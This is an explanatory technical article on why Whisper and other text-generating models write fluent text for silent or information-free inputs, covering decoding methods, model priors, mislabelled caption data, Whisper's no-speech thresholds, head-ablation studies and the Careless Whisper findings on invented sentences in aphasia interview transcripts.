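# Why models produce fluent text when the input carries no information

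## How a model chooses words when the input says nothing

Programs that produce text from a recording, a picture or a typed question often write fluent sentences when the input contains nothing to write about. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, sometimes transcribes silence as "thanks for watching". A language model given only a word or two may repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit. An assistant asked about a chest X-ray that nobody attached may describe the X-ray and name a disease.

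A silent recording given to a transcription model and a question about a missing image are both no-signal inputs, meaning they contain none of the information the task requires. The correct response to the first is an empty transcript, and to the second, a note that no image arrived. Models often produce something else, and the explanation starts with how they generate text.

### One token at a time

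A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. At each step it computes a probability for every token on the list, given the input and the tokens already written. A separate rule, called the decoding method, picks one token to add to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Whisper works the same way, except that its input is a recording.

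One token on the list means "end of text". A transcriber can return an empty transcript only if it produces this token before any word. Zolkepli (2026) points out in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper has no way to write silence and can only stop, which is what it does worst.

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the decoding methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of one leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values shift probability towards the top token, and zero amounts to greedy decoding. Beam search extends several unfinished texts at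 once and keeps the few that are most probable so far. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) explains that Whisper combines these methods, starting with a beam of five and switching to sampling at rising temperatures if its internal confidence measures look poor. Figures from two experiments on Whisper are therefore comparable only where the settings match.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, because the most probable first token sometimes leads to improbable continuations. The most probable text can also be strange. Welleck and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which practically never happens.

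### When the evidence drops out

Bayes' rule splits the probability of a text into two factors:

p(text | input) ∝ p(input | text) × p(text)

The factor p(input | text) measures how well a text would account for the input. A recording that sounds like "turn left" is likely if somebody said "turn left" and very unlikely if somebody said "good morning". The factor p(text) is the prior, the probability the model assigns to a text before taking the input into account. If the input is equally likely under every text, p(input | text) is the same for all of them and does not change their ranking or their shares of the total probability. The model's output then depends only on the prior.

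For a transcriber that had fully learned its task, silence would be overwhelming evidence for an empty transcript. The model falls back on the prior because it never learned that connection. Zolkepli gives a reason for this in the smaller recognisers that developers train on Whisper's transcripts. Their training clips are cut to the parts where people speak, so almost no clip has an empty transcript as its correct answer.

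Engineers can estimate the prior inside a speech recogniser. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, call it the internal language model. Computing it exactly would mean averaging over every possible recording, so they set the audio part of the network to zero and used what the rest predicted. Subtracting this prior and substituting one better suited to new material lowered the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words spoken) by up to 15.5% relative to the usual way of adding an outside language model. The prior therefore evidently affects the output even when the recording contains speech.

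The estimate is rough. *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning* (2022) warns that zeroing the audio part may put the network in a state that does not match its normal use. A silent recording also differs from a deleted one, because the network still converts the silence into numbers, which may make some texts more likely than others. Saying that the model falls back on its prior is therefore a useful approximation.

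The prior is easier to see in language models, because an experimenter can supply almost no input. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models 36 openings without a topic, such as "Actually,", and collected 256,000 continuations. The output differed by model family. Over half of what OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote was programming or mathematics, Llama's most frequent subject was literature, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. The share of continuations that degenerated into a repeated phrase ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and more than 96% of these repetitions continued to the length limit. Every model received the same openings, so the differences between families must come mainly from training.

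Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) derive much the same result for images from the training objective in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Every training question comes with the picture it is about, so the objective doesn't determine what the model should output when the picture is missing. If the model then averages over the pictures that usually accompany such a question, it will give roughly the answer for the most likely picture. The derivation assumes this averaging, but the model could handle a missing picture in other ways.

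Their other result needs no such assumption. The gap in training loss between the best possible model and the best model that ignores pictures equals the information that the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. If people nearly always ask about the colour of yellow bananas, that gap is close to zero, and training does little to favour a model that uses the picture.

Even so, models don't always invent content when the input is empty. *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for audio understanding, includes several models' descriptions of two silent segments. Audio Flamingo 3's output described a male voice saying "Thank you" amid the sound of a waterfall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's output indicated no speech in either segment. Two clips are only anecdotal evidence, but they show that a model can describe silence correctly.

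### A thousand silent clips

An invented example shows how the decoding method changes the outcome. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 silent clips. Of these, 350 carry an empty transcript, 400 carry "thanks for watching", perhaps because the text came from video subtitles, and 250 carry scattered phrases, all different and all beginning with different tokens. A model learns these shares perfectly. Given a new silent clip, it produces the following:

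| Temperature | "Thanks for watching" | Empty transcript | Some other phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the model's own probabilities) | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 21% | practically none |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Choosing the most probable whole output also gives the thanks every time. The thanks make up 40% of the data but 100% of the output, even though the model hasn't changed. The share of invented text falls from 65% to 57% as the temperature drops to 0.5, because the scattered phrases disappear, and then climbs to 100% as the temperature drops further.

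If the 400 thanks in the labels are instead split evenly between "thank you for watching" and "thank you for listening", the most probable whole output changes to the empty transcript, at 35% against 20% for each phrase. Greedy decoding still begins with "thank", because 40% of the labels begin with that word and 35% are empty, and it ends up producing a sentence with a probability of only 20%.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, calculate how few bad training examples can make a bad output the most probable one. They imagine training data in which a small share of the outputs comes from a fixed set of ten bad ones. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, the bad share must reach one third. If a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, a share of about 8 in 10^30 is enough, because the probability of a good output is split among so many abstracts.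 If one abstract in a trillion were bad, sampling would produce a bad one once in a trillion draws on average, but a search for the most probable output would return a bad one every time.

They also computed the most probable output of several real models exactly. It was the empty text for 57.7% of source sentences in a Chinese–English translation model, and for 70.7% of prompts in the basic version of the language model LLaMA. These models' most probable output is often empty when the user wanted text, which is the opposite of Whisper's problem.

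In the example with the clips, the model has learned exactly what its data contained and is still wrong because the labels are wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) classify this as "garbage in, garbage out" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but their proofs show that models would make errors even if the training text had none.

Mislabelled silent clips and a lack of silent clips are different causes. If an engineer deletes only the 650 mislabelled clips, 350 correct ones remain and the model learns to stop. Deleting all 1,000 also removes the correct examples, so the model goes back to writing from its prior.

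### No signal, weak signal and misreading

Silence is the extreme case. More often, the audio contains some evidence but the prior outweighs it. Say a speaker says "turn left" in a noisy clip. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clip is four times as likely given "turn left" as given "thank you", while the prior favours "thank you" by twenty to one. Combining the two gives odds of five to one for "thank you", even though the audio favoured "turn left".

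*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tests this kind of case by masking 30% of the audio in speech recordings. Whisper-small, one of the smaller versions, inserted 51,797 extra words, and 86% of these insertions were part of loops in which a phrase repeated, sometimes hundreds of times. The larger Whisper-large-v3 inserted 10,365, of which 35% were repetition. Wav2Vec2, a recogniser that ran without a language model, inserted mostly phonetic garble, and under 2% of its insertions were repetition. The systems differ in more than their decoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decoder's effect. Still, the contrast is large and fits the account that a recogniser without a component that has learned how text continues may still produce nonsense but seldom repeats the same phrase over and over.

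Misreading a clear signal is different from producing text when the input carries no information. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, give the example of "the sky" transcribed as "this guy". The two phrases sound nearly alike, and the error follows the audio closely. In real recordings it can be hard to tell whether a wrong word is linked to the sound, so Barański and colleagues ran Whisper on audio without speech, where any text is an error.

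### Four words, two of them disputed

Hallucination, in its broad sense, is output that the input does not support. Confabulation means filling a gap in the evidence with a plausible account, without intent to deceive. Psychiatry has used both words for much longer than computer science. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, the psychiatric researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) prefer "hallucination" for a speech recogniser, such as Whisper, that writes words when the audio is silent, because it resembles a person who hears voices. They prefer "confabulation" for a chatbot, because it has no senses to be deceived. Barański and colleagues make the same distinction. De Boer and colleagues stress that the resemblance is only in behaviour, since Whisper has no experience of hearing anything.

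Few authors keep to this usage. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for false details added to a real input, and use "mirage" for the confident description of a picture that nobody supplied. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

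"Confabulation" is more confusing still, because two technical definitions of it nearly contradict each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applies the word to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. Kim and colleagues apply the word to answers that stay wrong under every rephrasing and every decoding setting. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion" instead, because some attempts succeed. A detection rate for "confabulations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

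A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its answers are right. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The model in the example of the thousand clips is calibrated against its labels, but this doesn't help a user whose recording was silent.

Abstention means declining to answer, returning nothing, or saying that the input is missing. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, treats it as a range from a flat "I don't know" to an answer that expresses doubt. Training can make it common. When Kwon and Zou put their near-empty openings inside the standard chat format, which marks the text as a message from a user, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted instead of writing stories and exam questions.

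## Whisper on recordings that contain no speech

OpenAI released the Whisper model and its code in September 2022, so anyone can test it. More accurate recognisers now exist. Zolkepli mentions Canary-1B-v2, which has an average word error rate of 8.1% on 25 European languages, against 9.9% for Whisper-large-v3. These more accurate models haven't displaced Whisper, partly because it covers 99 languages. Much of Whisper's behaviour on silence follows from its design and training data, both of which OpenAI has described.

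### From sound to text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper's design. The model takes in exactly 30 seconds of sound at a time. A surrounding program cuts longer recordings into 30-second windows and pads shorter ones to full length, so a one-second clip reaches the model with 29 seconds of padding. In the original version, the program then measures the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 columns of 80 numbers for each window.

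A network called the encoder turns these columns into 1,500 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. A second network, the decoder, writes the text and is in effect a language model with access to the encoder's output. Both networks have layers, each with several attention heads that gather information from other positions in the text or the sound. The largest version has 32 layers in each network and 20 heads in each layer.

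Every transcript begins with a few special tokens. The first marks the start, and the second identifies the language or, if nobody speaks in the window, is a "no speech" token. The next tokens specify the task (transcription or translation into English) and whether to include timestamps. The no-speech probability is the probability the decoder assigns to the no-speech token at the first step.

Whisper's design includes a correct output for silence, the no-speech token, but the code that OpenAI (2022) released with the model blocks it. The code records the token's probability and puts a language token in its place. If the user hasn't chosen a language, the code picks the most probable one, even when the recording is silent.

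In the training format, the language token and the no-speech token were alternatives, so a language token appeared only before segments that counted as speech. Once the program inserts "English", the decoder is therefore in a position where, during training, there was always something to transcribe.

### Silence in 680,000 hours of captions

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with its existing transcripts. About 117,000 of these hours cover 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 pair foreign speech with English text. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, a 2025 survey, calls this weak supervision, because such transcripts are not guaranteed to be accurate.

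Radford and colleagues filtered the collection by removing transcripts that were in the wrong language or looked machine-made, for instance because they were all in capitals or had no commas. They also trained an early model and inspected the sources on which it made the most errors, where they found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. Some mistakes remained after the filtering. Most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations was English speech with English captions.

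Whisper's developers cut the training audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the part of the transcript spoken during it. They kept some of the segments without speech and used them to train the model to predict the no-speech token. Whisper's training data therefore included silence, unlike the data for the smaller recognisers, from which developers had removed everything except speech.

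What the model learned from these segments depends on how OpenAI identified them. The paper describes no separate speech detector. If OpenAI identified them from the transcripts, a segment of closing music with a subtitle credit in its transcript counted as speech, and the model learned to write the credit. The filters would not have removed the segment, since a person wrote the credit in the right language and with normal punctuation.

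Radford and colleagues noticed a related behavior during development. Early Whisper models tended to guess the speaker's name, nearly always wrongly. Many transcripts on the internet include the name, so the models learned to supply one even though a recording seldom reveals who is speaking. The team removed this behavior by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker names.

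### The decoding rules

Radford and colleagues added rules to catch bad output. Two checks determine whether Whisper keeps the result of its beam search at temperature zero or switches to sampling.

One check uses the average log-probability, the mean of the logarithms of the token probabilities. Text fails if this average is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. The other check uses the compression ratio, the length of the text divided by its length after a standard compression program has shrunk it. Repetitive text shrinks a lot, so a ratio above 2.4 indicates a loop. "Thanks for watching." written three times in a row still passes, and the ratio exceeds the limit only when the phrase appears roughly four times. If the text fails either check, the program tries again at temperature 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0.

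A further rule handles silence by discarding a window's text if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1. The rule requires both conditions because Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability alone did not reliably identify windows without speech. Mintlify, a documentation site, lists the same three thresholds as the current defaults.

The requirement for both conditions is how silence gets through. A stock phrase is exactly the kind of text to which a language model gives a high probability. The following cases use invented numbers, and in all of them the recording is silent:

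| Text the model writes | No-speech probability | Average log-probability | Compression ratio | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for watching." | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 | Keeps the text |
| The same phrase 20 times | 0.9 | −0.1 | Over 2.4 | Retries at higher temperatures |
| An improbable sentence | 0.9 | −1.4 | 1.0 | Retries, then discards the text if the last try is still below −1 |
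| An improbable sentence | 0.4 | −1.4 | 1.0 | Retries, then keeps the last try |

In the top row, the model assigns a 90% probability to there being no speech, but the user still gets a sentence. Averaging the log-probabilities makes this more likely. If the model gives the first token of a phrase a probability of only 5% and the next five tokens 95% each, the average log-probability is −0.54, well above the limit, because the five likely tokens outweigh the unlikely first one.

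Blocking tokens raises the score further. OpenAI's code blocks musical notes and opening brackets, which captions use for sounds and speakers' names. It also prevents the model from starting with a space or the end-of-text token. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers another widely used version of Whisper, lists the same block on the first token as a default. With this block, the model has to write something when timestamps are off, but it can still stop right after the opening timestamp when they are on.

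In another invented example, Whisper transcribes a window of piano music without timestamps. The model gives 50% to a musical note symbol as the first token, 25% to the end of the text, 15% to "Thank" and 10% to "So". The program blocks the note and the ending, which raises "Thank" to 60% and "So" to 40%. It then calculates the average log-probability, so "Thank" enters the confidence check at 60% rather than 15%. That check helps decide whether to overrule the no-speech probability.

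One update made the rules inconsistent by skipping the retries whenever the no-speech probability was high, to save time. Looping text could then go without a retry and still not be removed by the silence rule, because its log-probability was high. OpenAI's *Bugfix* later restored the condition that a window counts as silent only if the log-probability is also too low.

In long recordings, an invented sentence can affect the transcription of later audio. The program gives the decoder the text of the preceding window as context, unless it needed a temperature above 0.5 to produce that text. Whisper produces a stock phrase at temperature zero when it assigns the phrase high probability, so the phrase becomes context for the next window. One user had Norwegian recordings with a 50-minute lunch break in the middle. Whisper repeated a segment throughout the break and kept repeating it after the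 conversation resumed.

Radford and colleagues chose the rules for recordings full of speech. On seven collections of talks, interviews, podcasts and similar material, greedy decoding gave an average word error rate of 11.0%. Beam search lowered it to 10.6%, the retries did not change it, and the silence rule lowered it to 10.2%. In such recordings, a rule that discards real sentences does more damage than one that lets through an occasional "thank you", which may be why they set the silence rule so cautiously. They call the whole set of rules a workaround, and report that larger models mishear less often but that loops and transcripts unrelated to the audio are more persistent.

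### Text for four recordings in ten

Barański and colleagues measured what Whisper outputs when a recording contains no speech. In their first experiment, they assembled 301,317 files from four public sound collections. They used the files' tags to remove everything that might contain speech, other human voices or singing. They left out all music because the tags did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. They ran Whisper-large-v3 with the language set to English and the temperature at zero, which rules out the retries, and otherwise kept the default settings.

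Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the files, or roughly 121,000. Two phrases made up about 35% of that text. Looping occurred in 9.1% of cases, but the researchers reduced each loop to a single copy before counting phrases, so repetition doesn't inflate the 35%.

Some of the files probably contain a voice that nobody labelled. That can't explain much of the result, however, because people overheard in the background of 121,000 recordings would not keep saying the same two things. Whisper also returned nothing for almost 60% of the files, so it does not simply write from its prior whenever speech is missing.

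The sound can also affect the text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) give examples in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*. Whisper transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". Other transcripts could have come from any recording, such as "thank you" for a jackhammer and "so" for an idling engine. Barański and colleagues also found words for applause and imitations of animal noises in their transcripts. The encoder evidently passes on some information about the sound, and the decoder writes words that go with it.

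Clip length had a large and peculiar effect:

| Length of clip | Share of clips with text |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% |

Because the program pads every clip to 30 seconds, these rows also differ in how much silence it adds, with 29 seconds in the top row, 20 in the middle one and none at the bottom. The 30-second clips do worst, although they should do best if the padding caused the invented text. If the noise caused it, the one-second clips should do best, but at 52.1% they do worse than the ten-second clips. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala think the effect of length suggests that the decoder's step-by-step writing plays a part. It may, but that doesn't explain the dip at ten seconds, and nobody seems to have a tested explanation for it.

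Two researchers can run the same model on the same kinds of noise and get hallucination rates that differ by a factor of five, only because one used 10-second clips and the other used 30-second clips.

This experiment also differs from everyday use in its beam size. Barański and colleagues used greedy decoding, the default when a programmer calls OpenAI's transcription function. The command-line tool defaults to a beam of five. Radford and colleagues adopted the beam because greedy decoding looped more often, so it should affect at least the 9.1%. Its effect on single stock phrases is harder to predict. Searching for more probable text could produce an empty transcript, or it could produce a stock phrase more reliably than greedy decoding does.

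### Credits for subtitles that nobody asked for

The phrases Whisper produces differ between languages. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects reports from its users. In Arabic, complete silence becomes "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, one user got a line, dated 2017, crediting the subtitles to the broadcaster ZDF for its online service funk, and another got "Vielen Dank" ("thank you very much"). Romanian transcripts ended with a request to like and subscribe.

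When Whisper transcribes silence as Arabic or as German, only the language token in the input differs. The difference in output must therefore come from what the model learned to write after each token. Comparing the two outputs gives about as direct a view of Whisper's prior as a user can get.

The subtitle credits are stronger evidence of mislabelled training data than the thanks. People who make videos do say "thanks for watching", so a model could learn that phrase from correct transcripts of real speech, perhaps with the caption a few seconds late. But nobody reads out the subtitler's name. The credit appears on screen at the beginning or end of a programme, typically over music or silence, so it could only have entered Whisper's training data as the "transcript" of audio that didn't contain those words. Whisper then learned the association correctly, just as the model in the example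 of the thousand silent clips learned its faulty labels.

OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders can only infer its contents from the output. The reports are also anecdotes from users with different versions and settings, and the output can vary even within one language, as with the two German phrases. But a line that names a translator, or a broadcaster and a year, is too specific to be chance.

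In the description it published with the model, OpenAI gives the decoder a larger role. It suggests that Whisper combines transcribing the audio with predicting the next word from its general knowledge of language. This complements the caption explanation, since the captions account for which phrases appear and next-word prediction accounts for how a phrase, once begun, is completed fluently.

### A recogniser without a text-writing decoder

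If the decoder causes the hallucinations, a recogniser without one should hallucinate less. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of city noise, such as air conditioners and street music, each up to four seconds long. Any non-empty output counted as a hallucination. Whisper-large-v3 hallucinated on 99.97% of the clips, while Conformer-CTC-Large, an Nvidia recogniser without a decoder, did so on 13.52%.

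CTC stands for connectionist temporal classification. A CTC recogniser divides the recording into short frames and computes, for each frame, a probability for every token and for an extra symbol called the blank, which means "nothing new here". To turn the frames into text, the program merges neighbouring copies of the same token and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, the frames "s s – o o" become "so", and so do "– s o – –". The probability of a text is the sum over all the frame sequences that reduce to it:

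p(text | audio) = Σ p(a₁ | audio) × p(a₂ | audio) × … × p(a_T | audio)

Here a₁ to a_T are the symbols chosen for the T frames. Each factor depends only on the audio, whereas the corresponding factor in Whisper also depends on the words already written.

This affects how Whisper handles silence in two ways. First, Whisper is trained less often to output nothing. A recording has many more frames than tokens, so most frames in ordinary speech are blanks, and the recogniser learns to output the blank in every pause between words. Whisper's equivalent is the end-of-text token, which occurs only once per segment, usually after a sentence.

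The other effect is that one doubtful choice in Whisper can produce a whole sentence, because each token affects the probabilities of the next. "Thanks" makes "for" very likely, and "for" makes "watching" likely in turn. In a CTC model, a mistake doesn't spread this way. Suppose a four-second clip of noise has 100 frames and the blank has a probability of 99% in each. Greedy decoding chooses the blank 100 times and the transcript is empty. If a click in the noise makes a token more likely than the blank in one frame, that token appears in the transcript, but the probabilities in the other 99 frames don't change.

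The comparison does not isolate the effect of the recognisers' designs, because their training data also differed. Whisper may have learned from its training captions to write credits over noise, whatever decoder it had. A CTC recogniser can also learn some regularities of language, because its encoder processes the entire clip. One of the ten kinds of noise in UrbanSound8K is street music, so a few of the clips may contain singing. If they do, part of the 13.52% would be attempts to transcribe real words.

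Radford and colleagues suggested training a CTC model, which has no decoder, to learn how much of Whisper's robustness comes from its decoder. The same comparison would also help explain Whisper's output on silent clips. If both models were trained on the same 680,000 hours of audio, any difference between them on those clips would be due to the design.

### Three head positions out of twenty

Wang and colleagues then looked for the source of the invented text inside Whisper's decoder. They switched off its attention heads, specifically those that gather information from the text written so far, and counted how many UrbanSound8K clips still produced text. Heads have numbers from 0 to 19 in each layer, and the researchers treated all heads with the same number as one. Switching off number 1 alone reduced the rate by more than 30%. They then tried combinations of the most influential numbers,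 and checked each on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings with an easy ("clean") and a harder ("other") test set:

| Heads switched off | Clips with text | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
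| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

Without heads 1, 6 and 11, Whisper produced no text for about three quarters of the clips. Wang and colleagues conclude that these three heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations, and they then retrained only those heads to address the problem.

The finding is less neat than "three heads" suggests, because the three numbers cover 96 separate heads out of 640, three in each of 32 layers. Nothing in the model's design connects head 1 in one layer with head 1 in the next, so the experiment doesn't show that any single head is responsible. The effects aren't additive either. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than switching off head 1 alone, and switching off head 0 as well as the best combination made everything worse. Wang and colleagues also used the same clips to choose the heads and to measure the result.

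They classify the other 12 head numbers as robust to noise because switching off any of them raised the rate. But the rate started at 99.97%, so it could rise by no more than about three clips out of 8,732, which is too few to distinguish a helpful head from a neutral one.

Some of the machinery that writes words over noise seems to be separable from the machinery that transcribes speech, though not cleanly. The best evidence is the row for heads 6 and 11, where the share of clips with text fell by more than 40 percentage points while the word error rate on clean speech rose by only a quarter of a point. A damaged decoder might still simply write less, whatever the input. The rise in word errors from 2.12% to 3.57% on clean speech lends this some support, since the heads evidently help with transcription too.

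### One model, one dataset, three rates

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also ran Whisper-large-v3 on the 8,732 clips of UrbanSound8K, and they report text for 76.08% of them instead of 99.97%. A third figure comes from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), which gives 95.2%. The main difference lies in what the researchers did with the no-speech probability before they counted:

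| Source | Text discarded before counting | Clips with text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None mentioned | 99.97% |
| *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* | No-speech probability above 0.6 and average log-probability below −1 | 95.2% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | No-speech probability above 0.6 | 76.08% |

This order is what one would expect from the rules. Wang and colleagues measured how often the model writes something when nothing prevents it. The blocked first token does not fully explain their near-total rate, because the same set-up gave mostly empty transcripts after they switched off three head numbers. When the no-speech probability is the only test, as in the algorithm that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala print, the program removes the text of about 24% of the clips, but when the log-probability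 is added as a second condition, it removes only about 5%. If the runs were otherwise alike, the program would have kept the text for roughly four out of five clips that the model had marked as silent, because the log-probability of the text was high enough.

They probably differed slightly, since the software and its settings can vary in other ways. The gap is even wider for the smaller version, Whisper-small, with 67.0% when both conditions apply and 12.33% when only the no-speech probability counts.

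Changing the threshold affects how often Whisper produces text for noise as much as changing the model does. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested several thresholds on the medium-sized Whisper and averaged the results over three collections of noise. The model produced text for 13.08% of the clips at a threshold of 0.4, 29.49% at 0.6 and 42.75% at 0.7. It wrongly discarded 0.80% of real speech segments at 0.4, against 0.09% at 0.7. The developer who chose the default of 0.6 later explained that it had worked acceptably on a few datasets.

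Comparisons between model sizes are just as unreliable. On UrbanSound8K, the large model hallucinates more than the small one under both ways of counting. On FSD50K, a broader collection of sounds, the count with both conditions reverses the order, with 81.9% for the small model and 75.0% for the large one. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report exactly 21.35% for both sizes on that collection, which may be a copying error.

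The 40.3% rate that Barański and colleagues found is lower than any of the three rates for UrbanSound8K, and it measures something different. Their files came from four collections and excluded music and voices. They also standardised the transcripts, which removes punctuation and anything in brackets, so a transcript containing only a full stop becomes empty, whereas Wang and colleagues would have counted it.

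These percentages don't measure how harmful the text is. Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the clips that Wang and colleagues tested as the single word "so", and only 8.5% of the invented transcripts (742) were longer than five tokens. The 99.97% figure counts a stray "so" the same as an invented sentence, but a reader of a call-centre transcript might not notice the "so", while the sentence can change what the caller seems to have said.

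The 95.2% figure is probably the closest guide to how OpenAI's code handles short clips of city noise with its default settings, because the default rule also requires both conditions before it discards anything.

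## Invented sentences in the pauses of real speech

Most transcribed recordings are conversations, interviews or dictation, where silence comes as short gaps between words. Whisper invents text in these recordings too, and readers can easily miss it because it follows sentences that somebody really spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper did this, using the version that OpenAI offered as an online service in spring 2023.

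The study's recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group who don't. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder for people to express themselves. Long pauses are a common symptom. The interviewees talk about their lives, describe pictures and retell fairy tales, and the archive includes human transcripts of what they said. AphasiaBank licenses its recordings only for research, so they were probably not in Whisper's training data.

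### Two transcripts of every segment

Koenecke and colleagues cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. They sent every segment to the service twice, in April and May 2023, with the language set to English and the temperature at zero. They expected the real words to come out the same both times and the invented words to change. A program picked out the segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the human transcript. The researchers then checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187.

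One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed most of this correctly in both April and May, but in April it added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. Another speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly but added a sentence about a head on top of a "blood-soaked stroller".

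The 187 segments are 1.4% of the collection. They produced 312 transcripts with invented text, so 125 segments failed in both runs and 62 failed in only one. A single run therefore had invented text in about 1.2% of its transcripts.

Koenecke and colleagues classified 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, invented names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as thanks to viewers or links to websites, in 8%. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. The researchers judged harm by what the text contained and did not check whether any transcript hurt someone. About one in 220 of all the transcripts in the study contained a harmful invention.

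### More inventions for speakers with aphasia

The two groups differed in how they spoke as well as in how often Whisper invented text:

| | Speakers with aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 5,335 | 7,805 |
| Average length | 15.5 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| Average number of words | 12 | 16 |
| Average time without voice | 6.8 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Average share without voice | 41% | 15% |
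| Segments with invented text | 92 (1.7%) | 95 (1.2%) |

The difference between 1.7% and 1.2% has a p-value of 0.019, so a gap this large would be unusual if the true rates were equal. A standard test gives about this value when it treats all 13,140 segments as independent. But each person contributed about 30 segments, so if Whisper fails more often on certain voices or microphones, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The gap remained, at 1.8% against 1.2% (p = 0.044), when the researchers compared people of similar age, gender, race and education.

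Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the invented text came from pauses, when the model receives background noise instead of speech. They measured the pauses with voice activity detection (VAD), a separate program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. Segments with invented text were 29% non-vocal on average, compared with 26% for the other segments.

Even this small difference partly reflects who was speaking. People with aphasia produced about half of the segments with invented text but only two fifths of the rest, and they pause more whether or not Whisper fails. Among speakers with aphasia, the non-vocal share was 42.4% in segments with inventions and 40.6% in the others, compared with 16.2% and 15.4% in the control group. Because the differences within each group are so small, pauses alone would poorly predict which segments fail.

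The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each attribute changes the odds of an invention when the others stay the same. Its main terms were:

log odds = −6.447 + 0.951 × (share without voice) + 0.056 × (number of words) + 0.368 × (1 for aphasia, 0 otherwise) + …

The remaining terms covered age, education and similar attributes. The effects of pauses and word count were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the separate effect of aphasia was not.

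Putting the group averages into this formula gives rough effect sizes. Raising the share of time without voice from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds by about 1.28. Speaking four fewer words multiplies them by 0.80, which almost cancels the effect of the pauses. Aphasia itself multiplies them by 1.44, close to the whole observed gap, but this is the least certain of the three estimates. In a preprint of the study, Koenecke and colleagues measured pauses in seconds and used speaking speed instead of word count. They found a larger, statistically significant effect of aphasia, so how much of the gap the pauses explain depends on how one measures them.

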